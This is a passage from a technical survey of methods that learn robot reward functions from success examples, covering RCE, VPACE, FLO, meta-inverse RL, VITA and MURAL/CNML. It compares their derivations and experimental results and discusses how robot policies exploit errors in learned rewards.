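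The effect does change behaviour when there are several kinds of success. In a small navigation task with two groups of success examples, Eysenbach and colleagues found that RCE went straight to the nearer group when trained on a fixed, evenly distributed set of experience. When it collected new experience as it learned, the policy visited both groups, because the scores of frequently visited successes dropped. They consider this an advantage because the policy would still work if some of the examples turned out to be mislabelled. They relate this behaviour to a worst-case version of the problem, which avoids assuming how often the person visited each state. The optimal policy for that version matches its visits to the success examples as closely as it can. This resembles the imitation that VICE produces, and it may mean taking a slow route to success when a quick one exists.

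### The results and a re-test

Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with VICE, PURL and several other methods on seven simulated tasks with numerical states, such as closing a box, moving an object between bins and hammering a nail. Each method received the same 200 success examples and no rewards. RCE did best on all seven, and on the bin and hammer tasks none of the others made any progress. RCE needed only 20 examples for the pushing task and one for the drawer task.

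The strongest competitor was soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which doesn't learn a separate reward model either. It gives the success examples a reward of 1 and everything in the robot's experience a reward of 0, then runs ordinary value learning. SQIL made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

When given images as input, RCE learned to reach for an object whose position or size varied, and it was the only method to make progress on clearing an object off a table. But all the methods failed on image versions of the seven main tasks, so there is little reason to expect RCE to handle the real mug from camera images.

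The comparison has other problems. The PURL baseline used $\eta = 0.5$ throughout, a value tuned for demonstrations. For the bin task, Eysenbach and colleagues changed RCE to use the larger of two value estimates instead of the usual smaller one, which substantially improved its performance.

Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) re-tested RCE against SQIL in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* and found that SQIL matched or beat RCE almost everywhere, contrary to the original comparison. The SQIL baseline in that comparison used cross-entropy instead of SQIL's usual squared error, and it lacked RCE's ten-step targets. When they added those targets to the baseline in Eysenbach and colleagues' own code, it performed nearly the same as RCE. SQIL with squared error did better than both on average. Much of RCE's reported lead over SQIL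 therefore seems to come from the ten-step targets, with the new loss contributing little.

This also bears on how much harm mislabelled successes do. If SQIL draws equal numbers of examples and policy states, its average reward at a state is $p_+/(p_+ + q)$, which is exactly the falling reward described above, yet SQIL does well. This is probably because these tasks describe the scene by positions and velocities, which leaves no lighting or background to memorise, whereas Xu and Denil's failures came from images. Memorisation is therefore probably the more serious danger, and the falling reward matters mostly because it encourages memorisation.

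Ablett and colleagues also noticed that policies could earn a high return on the original door task by hitting the handle without grasping it, and on the original hammer task by throwing the hammer. Eysenbach and colleagues judged RCE by its return on those two tasks, so part of its success there may have come from similar behaviour.

### Errors in the learned value

A policy trained without a reward model can still exploit errors in its value function. The value function is trained partly on its own estimates, so an overestimate at one step enters the target for the step before. The policy then prefers the actions with the highest estimates, including any that are overestimated.

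Suppose that RCE's classifier wrongly outputs 0.99 for an action the robot has never tried. In RCE's loss, $w$ is then 99, so the previous action gets a target of 0.99 with a weight of 99, while a success example has a weight of only 0.01. A frozen reward repeats a false positive on every visit, whereas a mistaken value in RCE persists only if other mistaken values support it. Once the robot tries the action, its estimate moves towards $\gamma$ times the value of what follows. But if the states that follow share the mistake, the estimate shrinks by only about 1% per round of updates.

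Ablett and colleagues saw policies exploit such errors. Their method, value-penalized auxiliary control from examples (VPACE), builds on SQIL and adds reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing as simple extra tasks. Each task has its own success examples and its own policy, and a scheduler switches between the policies during an attempt. This greatly improves exploration but also fills the stored experience with unusual states. Without further measures, the value estimates for some of these states rose above those of real successes. On one block-stacking task and one insertion task, the policies went to these states instead of the goal, for example by grasping both blocks at once or nearly inserting the wrong block.

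The remedy follows from the rewards. If success states have the highest reward and the robot can stay in them, no state can be worth more than a success. VPACE adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,E\big[\max(Q(s,a)-Q_{\max},\,0)^2 + \max(Q_{\min}-Q(s,a),\,0)^2\big],$$

where $Q$ is the value estimate, the average runs over the robot's experience, $Q_{\max}$ is the average estimated value of the success examples, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible return. Suppose that the success examples average 8 and the state with both blocks in the gripper has an estimate of 9.5. With the paper's $\lambda = 10$, that state adds $10 \times 1.5^2 = 22.5$ to its loss. An estimate of 7.9 would add nothing.

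In the simulated block-handling tasks, runs without the penalty got worse as training went on, while VPACE solved every task. Two existing ways of restraining value estimates did not help, and changing $\lambda$ to 1 or 100 made no difference. The penalty did not help in the other simulated environments. On many of the hand tasks, policies sometimes worked even though the value estimates were far too high. On a real arm, with 50 examples per task, VPACE learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL by itself learned neither.

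The penalty applies only to estimated values above that of the average success. A failure valued just below this limit incurs no penalty, and the policy may still prefer it if it lies much closer to the start. The limit comes from the same value function, so it rises if the estimates for the success examples are inflated. All the tests used numerical measurements rather than images, so they don't cover an arm that blocks its own camera.

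Ablett and colleagues point out that the penalty would add nothing to RCE, since RCE's targets for the robot's own experience always stay below 1, the target for success examples. This bounds the targets but not the learned scores. By the formula above, a finished task can score as low as 0.5 once the robot completes it routinely, and an untried action with a mistaken score of 0.9 would then rank higher.

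### Labelling whole attempts

Recording how each attempt ended removes the mislabelling. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on attempts labelled only as successes or failures. The training target at the last step is the recorded outcome. At every earlier step, it is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model, which is also given the next image. The paper proves that this recovers the probability of eventual success at each step, given enough data and a perfect fit. The recursion is close to RCE's, but a success by the policy now counts as a success. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* relies on the same kind of labels. It guarantees that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but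 only where each action has a single certain outcome.

Wu and colleagues then use the prediction $\hat p$ as a reward, which brings back a way to exploit it. A robot that hovers where $\hat p = 0.5$ would collect 0.5 at every step for making no progress. They subtract 1, so that hovering costs 0.5 per step and finishing quickly is better. (In a task where an attempt can end early in failure, this could make failing quickly attractive.)

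The probability of success from a given state depends on the policy that acts from there, so an estimate goes out of date as the policy improves. In tests on real robots, retraining the reward model on new attempts raised overall success rates by 20% to 26% over the initial policies. In conditions unlike the training data, the gain was 35% to 36% over the initial policies and 15% to 20% over keeping the reward model frozen.

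## FLO: learning success classifiers for new tasks from a few examples

The methods so far learn a reward for each task separately. A classifier trained on 80 photographs to recognise a mug on a coaster doesn't help to recognise a fork beside a plate. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses meta-learning to apply what earlier tasks have in common to new ones. Its method, *few-shot learning of objectives* (FLO), first trains on labelled successes and failures from a hundred or more tasks. For a new task, the user supplies five examples of success and none of failure.

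### Adapting on successes alone

FLO uses MAML to choose the classifier's initial parameters $\theta$. Meta-training repeats four steps:

1. Sample a training task, such as "fork to the right of the plate", and draw a few of its success images.
2. Take a gradient step from $\theta$ on those images, all labelled as successes. This gives adapted parameters $\theta'$.
3. Run the adapted classifier on other images from the same task, both successes and failures, and compute its loss.
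4. Change $\theta$ to make that loss smaller.

In symbols, with $D_i^+$ for the successes in step 2, $D_i^{\text{test}}$ for the labelled images in step 3 and $\mathcal{L}$ for the cross-entropy loss,

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_{s \in D_i^+} \mathcal{L}(1, f_\theta(s)), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \sum_{(s,y) \in D_i^{\text{test}}} \mathcal{L}(y, f_{\theta_i'}(s)).$$

A gradient step that raised every score would do badly in step 3, because the failures would also score high. So negatives still influence the classifier, but they come from earlier tasks.

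### How the classifier learns what to ignore

A simplified version, in which only the last layer of the network adapts, shows why this works. Let $\phi(s)$ be the features that the earlier layers compute from an image, and let the classifier output the sigmoid of $z(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) + b$, with $w = 0$ at the start. The gradient step adds a multiple of each success image's features to $w$, so afterwards

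$$z(s) = b + c + c\,\bar\phi \cdot \phi(s),$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the success images' features and $c$ depends on the step size. A new image scores high if its features resemble that average.

Suppose the first of two features is $+1$ if the fork is to the right of the plate and $-1$ if it is to the left. The second is $+1$ if the robot's arm is on the right of the image and $-1$ if it is on the left. Take $b = -4$ and $c = 4$, so that $z = 4\,\bar\phi \cdot \phi(s)$. If the arm happens to be on the right in all five photographs, $\bar\phi = (1, 1)$. A success with the arm on the left and a failure with the arm on the right then both have $z = 0$ and score 0.5.

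If the earlier layers shrink the second feature to $\pm 0.1$, successes score 0.98 and failures 0.02 wherever the arm is. This lowers the loss in step 3, so meta-training pushes the network towards shrinking that feature.

This happens only because Xie and colleagues put the arm in a random position in every training image. They also added unrelated objects, called distractors, to about a third of the images. The classifier learns to ignore features that the researchers varied independently of success in these images.

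### Tests with planning and reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues tested FLO in three settings, with five success examples for each new task.

| Setting | Meta-training tasks | Unique labelled images | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arranging pairs of objects (physical arm) | 122 | 5,490 | 20 |
| Shaping a rope (simulated) | 360 | 11,800 | 30 |
| Walking to an object (simulated) | 100 | 10,200 | 9 |

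Learning a new task from a few examples therefore requires a large initial effort. The 5,490 images for the physical arm would be enough for 68 separate tasks with 80 images each. Negative examples took less effort to collect, because the simulated settings mostly reused successes from one task as failures for another.

Xie and colleagues set the reward to the classifier's predicted probability of success if that probability was above a threshold, and to 0 otherwise. They meant the threshold to reduce the effect of false positives, and chose its value using validation tasks.

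The FLO experiments on a physical arm used planning instead of training a policy. A separate model predicts what the camera would show after a given series of actions. The planner samples many such series, scores the predicted images with the classifier, and samples again near the highest-scoring series. The arm carries out the first action, and the planner starts over. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) describes this system in full. Its planner discards sampled actions outside an allowed range so that the prediction model doesn't receive inputs unlike its training data. This probably also limits the planner's ability to find the classifier's false positives.

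All the objects in the arrangement tests were new. A task counted as complete if more than half of one object was in the right position relative to the other. FLO succeeded substantially more often than two baselines that measured the distance to the nearest of the five example images. One baseline compared pixels, and the other compared codes from an autoencoder (a network that compresses images). In the cases that Xie and colleagues show, both baselines led the planner to match the arm's position in an example image while ignoring the task.

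About half of FLO's failures on single arrangements came from the planner or the prediction model, and Xie and colleagues estimate that at least 85% of the tasks could have been achieved with a suitable reward. FLO therefore probably completed roughly 70% or more of the tasks.

In the simulated settings, reinforcement learning replaced the planner. In the rope task, the median distance from the target shape was 0.27 for FLO, 0.54 for pixel distance, 0.59 for the autoencoder and 0.16 for a reward computed from the simulator's state. In the walking task, a person judged 45 trials. FLO succeeded in 77.8%, the autoencoder in 44.0% and pixel distance in 33.0%. The target objects in this task had appeared in meta-training, but in different combinations.

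These comparisons show that a learned classifier works better than distance to an example image. No baseline used a classifier trained on the same labelled images without meta-learning, so the contribution of meta-learning is unknown.

### Where FLO fails

Xie and colleagues expect little benefit if the tasks share no visual structure. A new task can even depend on something the classifier has learned to ignore. Suppose the user in the two-feature example wants the arm parked on the right, wherever the fork is. Five photographs show this, and by chance the fork is to the right of the plate in three of them, so $\bar\phi = (0.2, 0.1)$. With the arm feature still shrunk, a correctly parked arm scores 0.32 when the fork is on the left, while an arm on the wrong side scores 0.68 when the fork is on the right. The adapted classifier rewards the fork's position because that determined success in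 the earlier tasks.

On the physical arm, the most common failure involved distractor objects that the classifier had never seen. When an object has to reach an exact location, Ebert and colleagues recommend a different measure, based on pixels that the user marks, which also works better in clutter. They prefer the classifier for goals that many arrangements satisfy, such as placing a cup in front of a plate.

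Five photographs can also fit more than one goal. If an irrelevant detail has two equally likely values, all five show the same value with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 1 in 16. Among 20 such details, at least one will usually be constant by chance. The photographs can't show which constant details the user cares about, so the classifier relies on what mattered in earlier tasks. If those tasks included both "right of the plate" and "touching the plate", five pictures of a fork touching the plate's right edge fit either goal. FLO still returns a single classifier and doesn't indicate that another goal was possible.

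The adapted classifier serves as a fixed reward, and policies exploited it. In most of the rope tasks that went badly, Xie and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning had successfully optimised the learned reward. The policy had found rope shapes that the classifier wrongly scored as successes, despite the threshold. They suggest retraining the classifier on such failures, as VICE does. With only five positive examples, retraining would carry a high risk that the classifier memorises them, a problem Xu and Denil found in image classifiers trained on far more examples.

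### Starting from demonstrations

Meta-learning can also help inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) introduces MandRIL, which combines inverse reinforcement learning with MAML. The inner gradient step compares how often the demonstrations and the best policy for the current reward visit each state. It raises the reward of states that the demonstrations visit more often and lowers the reward of states that they visit less often. The outer loop tests whether the adapted reward explains other demonstrations of the same task.

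This requires solving for the best policy again at every step, so they used environments where dynamic programming could find it. One was a simulated house in which an agent had to walk to an object or location, or carry an object from one place to another. The table shows how often the best policy for the learned reward completed the task, given five demonstrations.

| Training before the new task | Carrying, familiar houses | Walking, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Walking, new houses |
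| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary training on all earlier tasks | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

The FLO experiments did not include this comparison. Ordinary training on the earlier tasks led to worse results than training from scratch, while meta-learning on the same tasks helped, mostly with carrying. Meta-learning's advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows. In a second environment, a map with objects and different terrain, training from scratch matched it at about 20 demonstrations.

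Xu and colleagues interpret the initial parameters $\theta$ as a prior over rewards. For a linear model, a few gradient steps from $\theta$ give the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$. They call this a coarse approximation for a deep network, but the intuition still applies to FLO. Five examples can change the classifier's parameters only slightly, so its predictions depend mostly on the initial parameters.

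*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) replaced the gradient step with inference. One network takes a single demonstration and outputs a code $m$ for the task, and a second computes the reward $f(s, a, m)$. An extra term in the training objective makes the reward depend on $m$. The training demonstrations don't need task labels.

The most informative test changed the environment after the demonstration. In a simulated maze, the barrier was moved to the other side, so copying the demonstrated route no longer led to the goal. Imitation policies got returns of about −29, while a new policy trained on the inferred reward got −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. On a four-legged robot with its two front legs shortened and disabled, a new policy trained this way got 153. The expert got 331, and every other method got negative returns.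 The inferred reward was good enough to train a policy from scratch in changed conditions, at least in these simulations.

### Adapting at test time and in context

Recent work applies the same ideas to larger models, which often predict progress on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of classifying finished states. For language models, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses MAML to fit a reward model to a new user from a few examples, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses MAML to fit a reward model to a new language.

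Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, describe a progress estimator that needs no examples of the new task. The user states the goal in words, and a frozen vision-language model called CLIP turns each camera image and the goal into a vector $z_t$. A small module $f$ with parameters $\theta$ then takes one gradient step per image on the loss

$$\big\| f(P_K z_t;\, \theta_{t-1}) - P_V z_t \big\|^2.$$

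Minimizing this loss trains the module to reconstruct one view of the input from another, which requires no labels. The two views, $P_K$ and $P_V$, were learned by meta-training on 2,986 demonstrations so that a step on this loss improves the progress estimate that follows. Because the module isn't reset between images, its parameters also store what has happened so far, which helps distinguish folding a shirt from unfolding it.

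Ziakas and Russo measured how well predicted progress followed the order of the frames in expert videos, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. They used ten sets of videos, nine of which had new surroundings, a new robot or both. VITA far outperformed GVL, a method that prompts a large vision-language model. But a recurrent network that stores history without any test-time gradient steps matched VITA's average of 0.69, although VITA scored higher on six of the ten sets. The measure is a weak test of a reward, since an estimator that only counted elapsed time would score 1.

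A second test checked whether each method scored expert videos higher than videos from a heavily randomised controller. VITA did so on all five sets, and the recurrent network did so on four.

Ziakas and Russo also used VITA's estimates as a reward on ten simulated manipulation tasks. The resulting policies scored 0.815, against 0.779 for the simulator's hand-written reward, with overlapping confidence intervals. These policies learned from a fixed set of expert recordings and didn't explore, so they had little opportunity to find states that VITA overrates. Exploration would add a further risk, because the robot's earlier images change how VITA scores later ones. They warn that updating the estimator at every step could be unsafe in deployment.

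Other systems learn the new task from one demonstration. *ProcVLM* (2026) fine-tunes a small set of added weights on one successful attempt at a task, such as closing an oven, and then judges other attempts, including failures and recoveries.

*VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't change any weights for a new task. Its progress estimator takes as input a video of one demonstration, the current image and an instruction. During training, the demonstration always came from a different attempt at the same task, and the estimator learned to match progress scores from *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a general reward model trained on 35 million samples. On eight tasks absent from training, its estimates correlated at 0.65 with people's progress labels, compared with 0.49 for a version without the demonstration.

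Including an example in the input doesn't always help. When Ziakas and Russo gave GVL an example, its average score stayed at 0.28. However, the example came from VITA's training tasks, and GVL's underlying model hadn't been trained to use it.

Macesanu and colleagues use the progress estimate to pick which part of a stored demonstration to show the robot's policy next. On the eight unseen tasks, this gave a success rate of 23.8%, compared with 6.2% for a policy without demonstrations and 15.0% for picking by visual similarity. With 80 trials per method, the difference between 15.0% and 23.8% could be due to chance. The policy doesn't train on the progress estimates, so nothing pushes it towards states where they are too high.

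## MURAL: estimating a success classifier's uncertainty and rewarding it

Li and colleagues use meta-learning within a single task, rather than across many tasks as FLO does, to estimate how uncertain a success classifier is about each state. Their method, MURAL (meta-learning uncertainty-aware rewards), then gives the policy more reward for states where the classifier is uncertain.

The case for MURAL starts with the maze described earlier, in which the path to the goal zigzags. An ordinary classifier gives almost no reward along the path, and penalising large weights (*weight decay*) produces misleading peaks in the reward. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) describes how the agent gets stuck behind the maze's last wall. The agent is close to the goal in a straight line there, so the classifier gives it a fairly high reward, and it exploits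 this co-trained reward by staying there and never exploring past the wall.

An ordinary classifier can give the same near-zero score to a corridor the agent has searched a hundred times and to one it has never entered. MURAL uses conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML) to tell them apart.

### Fitting the classifier once for each label

Ordinary training is *maximum likelihood* estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the labels in the data as probable as possible. CNML repeats this fit for every state $s$ that needs a score:

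1. Add $s$ to the data as a success and refit the classifier. Call the new parameters $\theta_1$ and record the probability they give to "success" at $s$.
2. Add $s$ to the original data as a failure instead and refit. Call these parameters $\theta_0$ and record the probability they give to "failure" at $s$.
3. Divide the first probability by the sum of the two.

The result is the reward:

$$r(s) = \frac{p_{\theta_1}(\text{success} \mid s)}{p_{\theta_1}(\text{success} \mid s) + p_{\theta_0}(\text{failure} \mid s)}.$$

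The two probabilities come from different models, so they don't have to add up to 1. Some invented numbers show what happens.

| State | "Success" after refitting as a success | "Failure" after refitting as a failure | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visited often, unlike the success examples | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Unlike anything in the data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Like the success examples, rarely visited | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

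In the first row, many similar failures stop the classifier from fitting the label "success". In the second row, no nearby data conflicts with either label, so the classifier fits both perfectly.

### The smallest worst-case regret

Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, justify dividing by the sum with a game against a better-informed opponent. The opponent also knows the correct label $y$ of $s$, but it must use a model from the same class and doesn't know which data point is the test. It therefore fits all the points together, including $s$ with label $y$, which gives the parameters $\theta_y$.

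Let $q(y)$ be the probability that our own prediction gives to the label $y$. The *regret* here measures how much worse we predict than the opponent, in bits:

$$R(q, y) = \log_2 p_{\theta_y}(y \mid s) - \log_2 q(y).$$

(This differs from a policy's regret, which is lost return.) Since we don't know the label, we look for the $q$ that minimizes the larger of the regrets under the two possible labels.

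CNML gives this $q$. To see why, let $Z$ be the sum of the two refitted probabilities. With CNML's prediction, $q(y) = p_{\theta_y}(y \mid s)/Z$, the regret is $\log_2 Z$ whichever label is correct. Any other prediction gives a lower probability to at least one label, and if that label is correct, the regret exceeds $\log_2 Z$.

For a state unlike anything in the data, $Z = 2$ and CNML's regret is 1 bit. An ordinary classifier that outputs 0.01 for the same state has a regret of 6.6 bits if the correct label is "success". CNML avoids such a large regret by incurring a small one whichever label is correct.

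If the opponent knew the test point, it could choose a model that fitted only that point, and no prediction could compete with it. Fogel and Feder acknowledge that their version may seem unfair to the opponent, because the predictor does know the test point. They also define a regret averaged over leaving out each point in turn, but could find only upper bounds for it. The original result still holds, and *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) gives CNML, under the name *predictive* normalized maximum likelihood, as the optimal predictor for a single next label.

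The guarantee concerns the labels in the training data, where "failure" means only that the policy visited the state. It doesn't cover whether the mug is really on the coaster or whether the resulting score makes a good reward. To support using the score as a reward, Li and colleagues rely on a connection with exploration and on experiments.

### From refitting to counting visits

The connection is exact when the classifier is a table with a separate success probability for each state. Let $G$ be the number of times a state appears among the success examples, and $N$ the number of times the policy has visited it. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the state's success probability is the share of successes, $G/(N+G)$.

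If we add the state once more as a success, the estimate becomes

$$p_{\theta_1}(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{G+1}{N+G+1}.$$

If we add it as a failure instead, the share of failures becomes

$$p_{\theta_0}(\text{failure} \mid s) = \frac{N+1}{N+G+1}.$$

The denominators are equal, so they cancel when we normalise:

$$r(s) = \frac{G+1}{N+G+2}.$$

This is the estimate that Laplace's rule of succession gives, which amounts to starting every state with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

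For a state that isn't among the success examples, the reward is $1/(N+2)$. It is 1/2 before the first visit, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98. The ordinary estimate is undefined before the first visit and 0 from then on.

*Count-based exploration* adds a bonus to the reward for each state and shrinks that bonus each time the policy returns there. In the tabular setting, MURAL produces this kind of bonus without a separate counter. The bonus is the main reward the policy receives until it reaches a state that resembles a success.

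However, the reward does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. A state with $G = N = 500$ also has a reward of 1/2, although a thousand labels have settled its success probability. The sum $Z$ does separate the two cases. In the table it is

$$Z = 1 + \frac{1}{N+G+1},$$

so $\log_2 Z$ is 1 bit for the unseen state and about 0.001 bits for the familiar one. Fogel and Feder propose this quantity as a measure of how much the data supports a prediction. MURAL uses only the normalised score, so its policy can earn the same reward from a state that more data would resolve and from one that it wouldn't.

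### Keeping successes above unseen states

With raw counts, a policy that had learned the task would get more reward by leaving to look for new states, because $N$ grows with every visit to a success while $G$ stays fixed. Suppose a true success appears 5 times among the examples and the policy has visited it 93 times. Its reward is $6/100 = 0.06$, far below the 0.5 for a state that has never been seen.

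Li and colleagues avoid this by training the classifier on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Their experiments used 150 success examples per task and evaluation datasets of 2,048 points, half drawn from the examples and half from the policy's states. Each success example therefore appears about seven times in each dataset.

Suppose that the 5 examples come from those 150, and that the 93 visits come from 10,000 recorded steps. On average, the balanced dataset has

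$$G = 1024 \times \frac{5}{150} \approx 34, \qquad N = 1024 \times \frac{93}{10000} \approx 9.5,$$

and the reward rises from 0.06 to about 0.77.

A success can still get a low reward after balancing. By the formula, a state scores above 1/2 exactly when $G > N$, which after balancing means the state makes up a larger share of the success examples than of the policy's experience. If the policy spent half its time in this one state, $N$ would be 512 and the reward would fall back to 0.06. The reward stays at 1/2 or above if the policy spreads its visits over the successes in the same proportions as the examples. VICE also pushes the policy towards these proportions. A classifier that treats similar successes alike pools their counts, so the problem should be smaller in practice than in a table.

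Balancing also makes the exploration bonus depend on a state's share of the recorded experience. Eight visits out of 1,000 steps give a reward of about 0.1, but the same eight visits out of 100,000 steps rarely enter the dataset, so the reward returns to almost 0.5. The policy may therefore explore the same neglected places more than once.

### What generalisation adds

A classifier that generalises between states can indicate where the goal is, whereas a table gives every unseen state the same reward of 1/2.

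Consider a corridor with the agent's start in the middle and the goal at the right-hand end. The data contains 100 failures near the start and 100 successes at the goal. The classifier is a threshold: it has one success probability for everything to the left of some point and another for everything to the right. (Fogel and Feder use this type of model in their simulations.)

The classifier can fit all the data perfectly whether we label an unseen state between the start and the goal a success or a failure. The threshold moves to the left of the state in the first case and to the right in the second. Because both labels fit equally well, the state's reward is 1/2.

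Now take an unseen state to the left of the start. The label "failure" fits perfectly, but "success" conflicts with the 100 failures that lie between this state and the goal. The best the classifier can do is to give everything on the left a success probability of 1/101. The reward is

$$\frac{1/101}{1/101 + 1} \approx 0.01.$$

The agent has visited neither state, yet the reward is about 50 times as large in the one towards the goal. Ordinary novelty bonuses can't produce this difference because they don't use the success examples.

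The same calculation shows that this classifier would discourage the agent from going left even if the only route to the goal began that way. Generalisation helps when states that the classifier treats as similar are also only a few actions apart. Li and colleagues say that this is roughly true in most of the environments they consider.

A classifier can also be too flexible. In *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, Zhou and Levine (2020) note that a very expressive model can fit either label at almost any query point without changing its other predictions. CNML then outputs nearly 1/2 everywhere, even where the data should support a clear answer. This could happen with camera images, because almost no image repeats exactly and a large network can memorise one image with either label. The reward would then carry no information about novelty or the task. Zhou and Levine reduce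 the problem by penalising large weights during each refit, and stronger penalties made the predictions less conservative.

So CNML doesn't supply a measure of uncertainty that is independent of the classifier. The choice of model decides which states count as familiar.

### Meta-NML: one gradient step instead of a refit

With a neural network, CNML requires two full training runs for each state it scores. Li and colleagues measured about 15 to 21 seconds per state, and a policy trains on many thousands of states.

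These training runs are nearly identical, because each uses the same dataset plus one extra point. *Meta-NML* uses MAML to exploit this. From a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ points, it constructs $2n$ learning problems. Each problem takes one point $x_i$, gives it a proposed label $y'$ of 0 or 1, adds it to $\mathcal{D}$ and asks the classifier to fit the result. The inner loop takes one gradient step,

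$$\theta'_{i,y'} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D} \cup (x_i, y');\, \theta\big),$$

and the outer loop adjusts the starting parameters so that this single step fits each augmented dataset well:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \sum_{y' \in \{0,1\}} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D} \cup (x_i, y');\, \theta'_{i,y'}\big).$$

To score a new state, the algorithm takes one step from $\theta$ with the label "success" and a separate step from $\theta$ with the label "failure". It then normalises the two probabilities as before.

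These learning problems, which the MAML literature calls "tasks", are different label assignments within one robot task, such as "this mug position is a success" and "this mug position is a failure". The classifier therefore learns to adapt quickly to a proposed label for the current robot task, and MURAL needs no data from drawers or doors to learn about a mug. Unlike FLO, it transfers nothing to the next robot task. MAML's outer loop normally tests the adapted model on fresh examples, but MURAL's uses the same augmented dataset as the inner loop, because the aim is to imitate a full refit to that dataset.

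The procedure needs two adjustments to work. One added point has little influence among 2,048, and with batches of 32, only about 1 batch in 64 would include it. Li and colleagues put the added point in every batch and reduce its weight so that its total influence stays the same. This makes the point's predicted probability much more stable from one gradient step to the next.

They also give more weight to data near the state they are scoring. A point at distance $d$ has weight

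$$K(d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2.3\, d}{\lambda}\right),$$

which falls to 0.1 at $d = \lambda$. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each task by trying several values. It thus sets how far a visit or a success example influences the reward around it, and choosing it presumably required comparing finished policies on the true reward.

A rough calculation shows how this could guide an agent. It assumes that near any state the classifier fits a single success probability to the weighted data, so the count formula still applies, with $G$ and $N$ replaced by sums of weights. In the zigzag maze, $\lambda$ was 0.5. If all 1,024 success draws lie at one point and the policy hasn't been nearby, the rewards are as follows.

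| Distance to the success examples | Weight of each example | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 0.0001 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

The reward rises towards the goal, even in places the agent has never visited. It also rises on the wrong side of a wall, because the weights use straight-line distance. But if the agent stops behind the wall, 1.0 from the goal, and half of the policy's sampled states come from there, $N$ is 512 and the reward there drops from 0.92 to about 0.02. A classifier with heavy weight decay can't make this local correction without also lowering the scores on the other side of the wall.

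(The real network has hidden layers and takes only one gradient step, so its rewards won't match these numbers.)

Li and colleagues compared meta-NML's output in the maze with that of a count-based classifier on a grid. With one gradient step, meta-NML approximated the counts fairly well in visited regions, and more steps brought it closer, but they used one step throughout. Matching the counts perfectly would remove the slope towards the goal, so MURAL is useful partly because it approximates count-based CNML imperfectly.

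Zhou and Levine had already proposed a different shortcut, which summarises the training data as an approximate Gaussian distribution over the network's parameters. Each refit then involves only the new point and a penalty for moving away from that distribution. They prove that the method approaches exact CNML as the dataset grows, under assumptions, such as convexity, that deep networks don't satisfy. Robohub reports that it often scaled poorly on MURAL's problems.

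The table gives the running times that Li and colleagues measured on one graphics card. An epoch is 1,000 steps in the environment plus the training that goes with them.

| | Ordinary classifier | Meta-NML | CNML with full refits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring one state in a maze | 0.0004 s | 0.0090 s | 15.19 s |
| One epoch, maze | 23.5 s | 39.1 s | 4 h 14 min |
| One epoch, picking up a ball | 20.2 s | 40.7 s | 5 h 45 min |
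| One epoch, robot hand | 48.4 s | 70.0 s | 4 h 53 min |

The MURAL paper extrapolates the epoch times for full refits from the time for a single state. Per state, meta-NML is between 1,600 and 2,300 times faster than a full refit, depending on the task. Robohub reports a speedup of about 400 times, which matches the speedup for a whole epoch in the maze, and estimates that full refits would take more than a month for one agent.

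Judging by the timings, MURAL also probably doesn't rescore replayed states each time it draws them, unlike VICE-RAQ. In the maze, meta-NML adds about 16 seconds per epoch, enough to score at most 1,700 states one at a time, or fewer than two of the 1,024-state batches the policy trains on. If MURAL keeps the old rewards, the policy may continue to train on a reward of 0.5 for a state that would now earn 0.01.

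### Seven simulated tasks

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, with five random seeds per task. They judged success from the simulator's state, using the thresholds below, which are in the simulator's own units unless stated otherwise.

| Task | Input to the classifier | Condition for success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zigzag maze | Agent's position | Within 0.5 of the goal, measured along the maze |
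| Spiral maze | Agent's position | Within 0.5 of the goal, measured along the maze |
| Pushing a puck | Positions of gripper and puck | Puck within 0.05 of the goal |
| Opening a door | Gripper position and door angle | Within 0.035 radians (2°) of the target angle |
| Picking up a ball | Gripper position and tightness, ball position | Ball within 0.06 of a point high above the table |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Body and joint positions | Within 5 of the goal, measured along the maze |
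| Robot hand moving an object | Object position only | Object within 0.06 of the goal |

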